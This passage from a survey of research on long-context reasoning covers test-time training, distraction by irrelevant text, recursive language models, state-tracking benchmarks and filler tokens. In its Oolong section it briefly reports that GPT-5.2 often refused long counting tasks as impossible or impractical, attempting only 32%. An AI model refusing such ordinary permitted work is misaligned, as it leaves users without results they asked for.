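The researchers also used two collections of more realistic tasks. LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions about documents, code and conversations, and ZeroScrolls combines questions with summarisation. The table gives average scores:

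| Test | Qwen3 model | Direct answer | Thinking | qTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| LongBench-v2 | 4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| LongBench-v2 | 8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 1.7B | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 4B | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| ZeroScrolls | 8B | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's headline gains from qTTT for the 4-billion-parameter model are 12.6 and 14.1 points over direct answers, but 6.1 and 8.6 points over thinking. Thinking also beat direct answers in every row, by up to 10 points, so its failure on long code and bank logs did not extend to these tests as a whole. qTTT's advantage was smaller on most summarization tasks, where finding one passage matters less.

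It is unclear how closely the computing budgets matched. By the researchers' rule of thumb, $N$ training steps on passages of $k$ tokens take about as much computation as generating $2Nk$ thinking tokens, which comes to 8,192 here. But by their timing measurements for the 4-billion-parameter model, the same training is equivalent to 1,365 thinking tokens for an input of 8,000 tokens, and to only 85 for an input of 128,000. If the model had 8,192 thinking tokens, as the description of the experiment states, then by the timing measurements thinking used far more computation than training and still performed worse. On the other hand, the researchers tuned qTTT's learning rate separately for each dataset.

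The 4-billion-parameter model did better when it divided its 8,192 thinking tokens among eight attempts and took a majority vote than when it used them all in one long chain. Its LongBench-v2 average rose from 33.5 to 36.6, still below qTTT's. With 32 attempts of 256 tokens each, the average fell to 19.8.

qTTT did less well in later tests. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a version of Qwen3 4B that always thinks before it answers. On LongBench-v2, qTTT raised accuracy from 30.7% to 34.0% for inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens but lowered it from 46.7% to 44.7% for shorter ones. On a third collection, LongBench-Pro, it barely changed accuracy for long inputs and raised it slightly for short ones.

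The choice of passages seems to be the main difficulty. Zhu and colleagues tested a related method that also trains on random passages, and accuracy on LongBench-v2 fell from 40.4% to 38.9%. When GPT-5.5 was shown the correct answer and chose the passages, accuracy rose to 45.9%. The correct answer isn't available in real use, so the researchers had the model itself pick up to eight passages that seemed relevant, train on them, and then answer from the full input. This improved accuracy by 4.6 points on the longer LongBench-v2 inputs and by about one point or less elsewhere. *EASE-TTT* (2026) also selects evidence before training on it.

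Other forms of test-time training have also had mixed results. *Exploring The Effectiveness of Test Time Learning In LLMs for Long Contexts* reports gains on short inputs, but these stalled or reversed between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) improved four models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on the RULER tests at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but it requires additional training beforehand.

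### Irrelevant text shortens reasoning

A long input can weaken reasoning even when there is nothing to find. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models complete, clearly stated problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. These are the results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
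|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much. The largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, occurred when Gemini answered a graduate-level science question after an unrelated one in the same chat, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. When the same science questions followed the Shakespeare extract, GPT-OSS wrote about two thirds less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In a closer analysis of two of the models on mathematics, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

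The plays did not seem to confuse the models. When Qwen3 32B mentioned the plays at all, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. With the plays included, it reached a first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point, where a model typically checks its work, was 36% shorter.

To separate the effect of the input from that of the reasoning already written, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought and had the model write them again. With only the problem in the window, 21% of the chains ended within those 64 tokens. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the problem, 46% did, and words such as "wait" and "but" became much rarer. The model also expressed more confidence in the same partial solutions when the irrelevant text was present.

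Making the models continue reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers took the chains of thought that followed Shakespeare's plays in the context and added an instruction to check everything again. With the plays still in the context, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When the researchers removed the plays before the check, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored when given the problem alone. Qwen3.5 improved less and stayed about five points below its normal score even without the plays.

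Prompting the models to use maximum effort lengthened their reasoning slightly, but irrelevant text still shortened it. Training Olmo 3 7B on examples with irrelevant text restored most of the length, but the model still scored lower on a set of easier mathematics problems with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text (93.8%) than without it (96.1%). The effect therefore involves more than the number of thinking tokens, and Rodionov and colleagues do not identify the mechanism inside the models. Their tests used artificial distractions, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain.

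### Rereading in pieces

If irrelevant text is the problem, a system can have the model read the input in smaller pieces. In the earlier example, the target got at most 1.5% of the attention among 10,000 distractors. In a piece with only 100 distractors, it can get up to 60%.

Programming agents already work this way. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of them when it worked as an agent that could open files and run commands step by step. Its full working history usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and failed attempts tended to be longer than successful ones.

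When the model instead received 64,000 tokens of code, including every file it needed to change, and had to write the correction in a single attempt, it fixed none. Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed 7%. Length may not be the main reason, because many corrections had wrong line numbers or referred to nonexistent files, and an agent can notice and repair such mistakes. Raju and colleagues did not test single attempts with short inputs, which would have separated the effect of length from the effect of having only one attempt.

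Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models extend the idea to inputs of any length by storing the input outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model starts with only basic facts about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it into pieces and passes pieces to other copies of a model with a question about each. The code stores their answers in more variables, and only short extracts return to the main model's window.

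The recursive system used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini to read the pieces. The researchers compared it with ordinary GPT-5, which has a 272,000-token window, and with a system that summarised the input each time the window filled up.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
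| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding all matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The zero for the research questions only reflects that the documents did not fit in the window. The matching task is more informative because its input fits easily and GPT-5 was already using its ordinary reasoning. The task requires comparing nearly all the entries with each other, which a program can organise in a loop. Without calls to other copies, the recursive system still scored 43.9 on this task. On classifying and counting, it scored only 36.0, less than GPT-5 alone, and had to rely on keywords instead of having other copies read each entry for its meaning.

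Besides letting a model think longer, these methods bring in text from outside the window or, when the whole input would have fit, give the model a shorter and cleaner text to read. The code can also search and count exactly, outside the language model. InftyThink carries notes from one window to the next, but these methods keep the original available, so the model can return to a detail it first overlooked. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related way of organising the reasoning itself, in which a model solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer.

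The results depend on how well the main model divides up the work. Qwen3-Coder 480B scored only 23.1 on the matching task because it often made errors in its code. Letting its copies make further calls lowered its score on classifying and counting from 48.0 to 26.0. A typical recursive run cost less than a run of the ordinary model, but a few much more expensive runs, in which the system struggled to find an answer, raised the average.

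## Tracking changes and learning patterns across a long input

For some questions, no passage in the input contains the answer, so even a perfect search would not find it. The model has to compute the answer from the whole text. State tracking means working out the state of something after a series of changes. Pattern learning means inferring how someone or something tends to behave from many observations.

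### Cups and rock-paper-scissors

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 1, and finally 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 5, stays there during the second swap, moves to position 1 and ends up in position 4. An observer needs to remember only where the ball is now, even after a million swaps, so in theory a small context window can suffice. But the observer has to follow every swap. Anyone who missed the first one would think the ball was still in position 2.

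In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player who has just won repeats the winning move 60% of the time. In ten wins, an observer might see four to eight repeats, so ten wins are too few to tell this habit from chance. In a thousand wins, the share of repeats will usually be between 57% and 63%. More text therefore improves the best possible prediction, whereas a longer list of swaps only adds work. If a model predicts the player worse after reading more games, the gap between its loss and the best possible loss must have grown by more than the best possible loss fell.

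### The LEAPS benchmark

Yen and colleagues created LEAPS, published in October 2026, to test how well models track changes and learn patterns across a long input. Six of its twelve datasets are synthetic, and the other six come from real code, games, markets and news. Each naive baseline is a sensible guess made without keeping track of the details.

| Ability | Dataset | What the model must work out | Naive baseline |
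|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Cups | where three balls are | random cups |
| State tracking | Coins | how many coins three piles hold after additions, removals and swaps | the starting numbers |
| State tracking | Order book | how many shares a new order would trade, and at what price | the order's own quantity and price |
| State tracking | Model development | a command that advances a given goal | none |
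| State tracking | Code tracking | what a few lines of code say after many edits | the original lines, which are always wrong |
| State tracking | Commit order | which two neighbouring edits are in the wrong order | a random pair |
| Pattern learning | Rock-paper-scissors | the probabilities of both players' next moves | one third for each move |
| Pattern learning | Review ranking | how a particular judge would rank new papers | the order in the prompt |
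| Pattern learning | Chess | a particular player's next move | a random legal move |
| Pattern learning | Market data | a price movement, from five options | no movement |
| Pattern learning | Social media | a price movement, from posts and five options | no movement |
| Pattern learning | Forecasts | the probability of an event, from news articles | an earlier market estimate, or 50% |

Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the five commercial models on up to 512,000. Thinking models had about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. To test what the models could do by themselves, the researchers told them not to rely on code for state tracking.

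Many models did almost equally well at every length on the recall tests used for comparison. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 100% at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000. On LEAPS, scores fell by as much as 80% over the same range. State tracking declined steadily, while pattern learning sometimes improved at first and then declined.

At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall. But on cups, coins and the order book they were often no better than the naive baselines, and sometimes worse. Across all 30 models and all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the average score on cups was 25.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing. The averages on the two market datasets were about 23%, also compared with 20% for guessing, but price movements may be so unpredictable that no model could do much better.

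Scores on short inputs also depend on the kind of change. In the main version of the coins task, most changes add or remove a coin, and a model can total these in any order. When 90% of the changes were instead swaps between piles, scores on short inputs fell by up to 50%. At 128,000 tokens, models scored about 60% on both versions, less than they would get by repeating the starting numbers.

### Thinking models and their base models

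Several thinking models did worse than their base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and reason. The table shows average state-tracking results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below each dataset's mean.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base | 0.46 | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
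| Qwen3.5 35B, thinking | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, base | 0.11 | −0.22 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Nemotron 3 30B, thinking | 0.05 | −0.78 | −0.99 | −1.06 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

Thinking helped Qwen3.5 35B on inputs of 8,000 tokens but hurt it at 16,000, roughly the length at which a 16,000-token budget becomes too small to copy out the whole input. Yen and colleagues found that many models tried to write out every step until the budget ran out. On one cups problem, a Qwen model ran out partway through swap 817.

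A model that stops without an answer scores zero, while guessing scores about 20% on cups and over 60% on coins. Yen and colleagues attribute the base models' better answers to their hidden states, but much of the advantage may come from always giving an answer. At 128,000 tokens, the base version of Qwen3.5 35B scored only slightly above the naive baseline.

Copying everything was also unnecessary. The cups task has 100 tables with five cups each, and the question is about only one table. If a swap takes about 12 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 10,700 swaps, about 107 of them at that table. A model could write down the balls' positions after each of these swaps in well under 16,000 tokens. It would still have to find them all, and a model with a 1% chance of missing each one would succeed only about one time in three.

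The researchers also varied the thinking budget on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Raising the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improved some scores, but raising it again to 32,000 helped little or not at all, and the chess score at 128,000 tokens fell. Recall hardly changed with the budget. But even 32,000 tokens is only half the length of the shorter inputs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a model had room to finish copying.

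A common failure in pattern learning was settling on a simple but false rule. On a market question, GPT-OSS 120B found that the price movement in one example matched the last number in the data. It found the same match in a second example, then applied the rule without checking the rest of the input and got the answer wrong. A larger budget does not help when a model stops checking after two examples.

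### Switching off thinking in Gemini

Base and thinking models also differ in their training, so it is cleaner to compare the same model with thinking on and off. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one experiment, unrelated words sat on a hidden grid or line. For grids, the model received a random walk between neighbouring words, and for lines, a series of random pairs of neighbours. It then had to predict a possible next word, which required learning from the input which words were neighbours. Flash often predicted much better with thinking switched off than on, especially for lines.

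Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, often made worse predictions when the researchers limited its thinking to 128 tokens. They used a limit because its thinking cannot be switched off completely.

Lepori and colleagues found that the hidden states of open models come to reflect the layout of the grid or line as the model reads. They tentatively explain Flash's results by suggesting that it may have a similar internal map that it can use directly, while a written chain of thought may introduce mistakes. They could not examine Gemini's hidden states to check this.

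A second task required the models to infer a rule from examples, such as always naming the word two rows further down. Limiting Pro's thinking also hurt its performance on this task, while the results for Flash were mixed. With thinking, both models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, but accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out the grid from the random walk. The models could apply the rule, so their main difficulty was building a usable map.

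### Classifying and counting across a whole text

Aggregation tasks also require the model to use most of the input. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) includes long lists of short texts, such as headlines and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to find the most common topic, or determine whether one kind of review became more frequent after a certain date. The texts have no labels, so the model has to classify them itself. A second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons role-playing games, with questions about dice rolls and spells.

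On the lists, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 at 8,000 tokens to 46.4 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9 to 62.4. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every text, four models improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in picking out the relevant entries and adding them up.

Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano on short lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens, and at 256,000 it was slightly worse than low effort. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps as long as the model has room to write out a label for every entry.

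In one model family, thinking models scored higher than versions that answer directly, but in another they scored lower. At 64,000 tokens, the thinking versions of two Olmo models scored 33.3 and 34.5, while the direct versions scored 21.5 and 21.1. Qwen3 4B scored 34.4 without thinking and zero with it. The thinking version almost always used up its 256,000-token output limit without giving an answer.

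Larger models had this problem too. On lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of tokens on 64% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. GPT-5.2 more often refused, calling the task impossible or impractical. It attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

Thinking was far more useful in a test by Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. Models received about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens, and had to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. In a harder version, they had to find the longest such run. Other versions added near misses, in which one pair was the wrong way round. Each cell gives the accuracy with high reasoning effort, followed by the accuracy with none or, for Gemini, low effort:

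| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strings in order | 97% / 25% | 62% / 2% | 43% / 45% |
| Longest run | 23% / 5% | 12% / 0% | 2% / 15% |
| Near misses scattered through the list | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Near misses close to the answer | 98% / 30% | 70% / 5% | 64% / 5% |

These models could write at most 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It fell to 10% when the researchers used shorter strings, which fit 60,000 of them into the same number of input tokens. The amount of checking matters as well as the length of the input. The scattered near misses probably did so much damage because the models had to find and reject each one separately.

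*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn and apply new knowledge from their input. It reports that as inputs grew longer, every model got worse, but high reasoning effort helped more. By contrast, in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a chain of thought over the full records raised one model's accuracy only from 28.7% to 31.0% and lowered another's from 43.1% to 36.2%. Giving the first model a ready-made running total raised its accuracy to 92.0%, partly because the input was then much shorter.

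### Budget, training or architecture

GPT-5.4's improvement shows that the token budget is part of the problem. But Qwen3 4B failed even with 256,000 tokens, and the cups task requires far less writing than some models attempted. How a model uses its budget seems to matter at least as much as how large it is.

Long inputs also cause errors on tasks with only a few steps. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on inputs of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Retrieval stayed perfect and accuracy at counting common words fell only to 90%, but accuracy at following a variable through six assignments fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Because the number of assignments stayed at six, the longer text must have caused the decline, perhaps through score dilution.

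Architecture also matters, since He and colleagues' small models could follow long lists of card moves only by writing down intermediate results. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), any model with a fixed number of layers has this limit once the list is long enough, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, but a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input is sufficient. Three of the ten models in that study solved all five documents with 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. Five documents are too few for a precise comparison, but some models could evidently do the task.

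The order of reading may also matter. In Oolong, the question comes after the list, so the model computes the hidden states for each entry without using the question. In *Trace as State* (2026), the model reasons once, then rereads the input with that reasoning placed in front. This generally worked better than placing the reasoning after the input.

A model can also carry a hidden state along as it reads. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a model to do this, and it handled lists longer than those in training better than a model with a written chain of thought did, though the tests went up to only 100 changes. Such a mechanism is not enough by itself. Kimi Linear has components that update a running state, but in LEAPS it did equally well on the order book whether the orders were presented forward or in reverse. Most of the other models tested showed the same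 pattern, which suggests that these models were not following the orders one by one.

Training probably explains much of the difference between models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that models tracked the same sequence of changes much better in a format taken from the RULER tests than as edits to named spreadsheet cells. A limit on the number of layers would not by itself predict such a large effect of wording. Yen and colleagues also suspect that current training for reasoning can weaken other long-context abilities. Some trained models do track changes well while reasoning. Shan and colleagues could read the running count from Qwen3 8B's hidden states with 98% accuracy as the model listed records. When it answered directly, they could read the count from the hidden states of the original records with 46% accuracy.

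### What the ban on code leaves out

A short program can follow any number of cups without error, so LEAPS is a poor measure of how well a model would do as an agent with programming tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares systems built on GPT-5 on Oolong lists of up to four million tokens. The model scored 59.2 when given the entire text, while a recursive language model scored 64.4 and a coding agent scored 71.8. In Zhang and colleagues' recursive system, GPT-5 calls copies of GPT-5-mini. Letting those copies call further copies, up to three levels deep, raised the system's score from 58.0 to 76.0 on the task of finding all matching pairs of entries.

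Code helps less when a program cannot easily interpret the text. For the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues built an agent that could search the text and run code. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 did when it read the transcripts directly.

Models that use tools still need to remember their progress. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a GPT-OSS model had to compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. It succeeded when the software returned its earlier reasoning to it at every turn. It failed without that reasoning, and also when the same text appeared as an ordinary message instead of in the channel reserved for reasoning.

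Yen and colleagues justify their ban by pointing out that many real tasks are too unstructured for a program. But *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* proposes dividing the work between a language model and an exact procedure. Models usually understand a single event correctly, so the language model can turn a sentence such as "Anna and Ben traded rooms" into a swap, and the procedure can apply the swaps in order.

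## Extra computation without meaningful words

A chain of thought gives a model both text to read back and more computation before it answers. To separate these effects, researchers replace the text with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. If a model did as well after dots as after real reasoning, the words would not matter. The random continuations in Du and colleagues' tasks and the irrelevant steps in the Bayes-net experiment gave conflicting evidence on whether the words matter.

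*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test that gave a large model strings of dots in place of a chain of thought. The strings were up to as long as the longest chain of thought sampled for each question, and the test found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler than when they answered directly.

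### What dots can do

Pfau and colleagues looked for a problem where dots should help. In their version of the 3SUM problem, a model receives a list of short digit strings and must say whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every column. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both columns.

A list of twelve strings has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots, the model can use each dot to add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. At the answer position, it then checks whether there was a match at any dot. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the results at other dots, so the work needs only a few layers. Without dots, the model has to do all this in the few positions the list takes up.

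Four-layer models with 34 million parameters learned to solve this task perfectly with dots. Without dots, they fell further behind as the lists grew to twelve strings, even with five times as many training steps.

The models learned to use the dots only when their training included written solutions that split the work into independent pairs. They did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning.

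### What dots cannot do

Following a ball under a row of cups requires sequential steps, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one. When a model writes out a result, that result goes back in as input, but other positions can use a result held in a filler dot's hidden state only in a higher layer. In a model with 32 layers, the chain of dependent steps therefore ends after 32 layers, however many dots there are. Having the model generate the dots itself doesn't remove this limit, because only another dot goes back in as input.

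A list of swaps can be worked out in fewer sequential steps by combining them in pairs. The first two swaps combine into one rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and these can combine in turn. A list of 1,024 swaps then takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But each round needs the results of the round before, so a long enough list still needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

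Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three explanations for why reasoning helps: the meaning of the written steps, the model's hidden states, and the amount of serial computation. Wang counts the filler results as evidence for serial computation. This seems doubtful, because filler adds positions that the model processes in parallel and doesn't add serial steps.

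According to Wang, the best support for the first explanation would come from an experiment that keeps the amount of computation fixed, changes the meaning of one written step, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. The multiplication experiments that replaced intermediate results with random values came close. Wang still considers hidden states the best default explanation for reasoning in general, but allows that written steps matter more in tasks that require them.

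### Filler and repeated questions in large models

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition math problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The models had to answer immediately, but some prompts included the numbers from 1 to 100 or 1 to 300 after the problem, or stated the problem several times.

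On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting. Telling the model that the numbers were distractors hardly changed its accuracy, so the gain does not seem to depend on how the prompt describes the filler. Counting to 3,000 was no better than counting to 300.

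Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore improved its accuracy about an eighth as much as written reasoning did.

The results on arithmetic varied much more between models:

| Model | Problem once | Counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
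| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

The small changes for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 could be chance, and so could GPT-5.2's change with counting. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than filler. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with counting here, although counting had improved its answers to two-hop and three-hop questions.

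Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found clearer gains in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question:

- adding a given number to one recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- finding a letter in a recalled name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana
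- solving a short chain of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?"

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter in a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

For the two-fact questions, the filler was 50 dots for DeepSeek and 50 counting tokens for Kimi. Filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek's answers, but the net gain was small, so it must also have made a fair number of correct answers wrong.

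Filler placed before the question did not help. These models process text from left to right, so computation at positions before the question cannot use it. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, and very long filler gave diminishing returns. Qwen3 480B, despite its size, improved only slightly on the letter questions, from 43% to 47%, and did not improve on addition.

DeepSeek V3 gained nothing measurable from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic but nearly doubled its score on Brauer and colleagues' equations. The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. The equations need about four operations, while Greenblatt's expressions need five to seven, often with awkward intermediate results. More positions will not help if a calculation has too many dependent steps for the model's layers. But neither study used the other's problems, and their prompts also differed.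 The length of the filler is unlikely to be the reason, since every length that Brauer and colleagues tried helped on the equations.

### Reading values from the dots

Brauer and colleagues also examined what the models compute while processing the filler. They used the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the model's final output step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a list of tokens with probabilities. At a dot after the tungsten question, for example, the most probable token might be 74, tungsten's atomic number.

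Their full procedure does not need to know the correct values:

1. Software records the hidden states at every layer and every filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens to the upper half of the layers and subtracts each token's average probability over many questions. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. It adds up the scores over all layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
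4. Another language model receives this list, without the question or the answer, and guesses which numbers or concepts the first model was working with.

When DeepSeek V3 answered one-fact addition questions correctly, the recalled fact was among the top two numbers 84.8% of the time and among the second model's top two guesses 94.3% of the time. On two-fact questions, the top two numbers were the two facts only 35.2% of the time, but the second model found both facts 82.3% of the time.

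Some of that last improvement comes from the second model's own knowledge. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, it still output both correct numbers 39.2% of the time, presumably because the list also contained fragments of the elements' names. The equations contain no such clues. For them, the key intermediate value was among the top two numbers in 82.1% of cases, and the second model added almost nothing.

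In two-fact addition, the first fact was easiest to read near the start of the filler, and the second was easiest to read later in the filler. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

To check that the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took the stored attention data at the filler positions for one question and inserted it while the model was answering another. In one-fact addition, this moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, replacing the data at only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing it at all the filler positions.

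On the equations, the intermediate values appeared over the dots in the same order of layers as when the model answered without filler. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread the computation of an ordinary forward pass over more positions without making it deeper. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, but it agrees with the theory. It also suggests why filler can help with a short chain of dependent steps. If the chain already fits into the layers, the model may complete it correctly more often when it has more positions to use.

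### How much a model can do without writing

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), also by Greenblatt, measures this ability by how long a skilled student would need to solve the same problems. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, has a 50% chance of solving a math problem that would take the student 3.5 minutes. This time doubled about every nine months across successive models.

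Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with thinking switched on, to estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant. He then used these estimates with a method from the research organisation METR to find the problem length at which each model succeeds half the time. Repeating the problem increased this length by a factor of about 1.3 in models that benefit from repetition.

The 3.5-minute figure depends on a model's guesses because no students took part, though Greenblatt considers the guesses roughly reasonable. The problems were also easy and heavy on arithmetic, which is difficult for computers and people in different ways. The estimate provides little evidence of how long a model could plan or analyse a document without writing. If the trend continued, models released a year later would manage about nine minutes.

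### Repeating layers in theory

Looped models reuse the same block of layers several times before producing a token. This adds depth that filler cannot provide, because each loop can build on the results of the one before.

The theory compares transformers with circuits. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$ and gates can take majority votes. In $\mathsf{TC}^d$, the depth may grow in proportion to $(\log n)^d$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that for a slightly idealised transformer

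$$\text{filler alone} = \mathsf{TC}^0, \qquad \text{filler and } (\log n)^d \text{ loops} = \mathsf{TC}^d$$

where the amount of filler may grow as any fixed power of $n$. Filler makes the circuit wider and loops make it deeper. Under standard conjectures, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ doesn't include tracking an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements of five cards, so no amount of filler is enough for that task.

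*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or on how many numbers the model uses per token, but do depend on numerical precision. If precision stays fixed as inputs grow, the model is limited to circuits without majority votes. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler expands what the model can compute even then.

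A modest number of loops can be enough for some problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, is enough to track a state with a fixed number of possible values and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to track such a state over 107 symbols, and 80 layers over 440,000. These figures assume suitable weights, and current models' poor results on the cups task show that training often doesn't find them.

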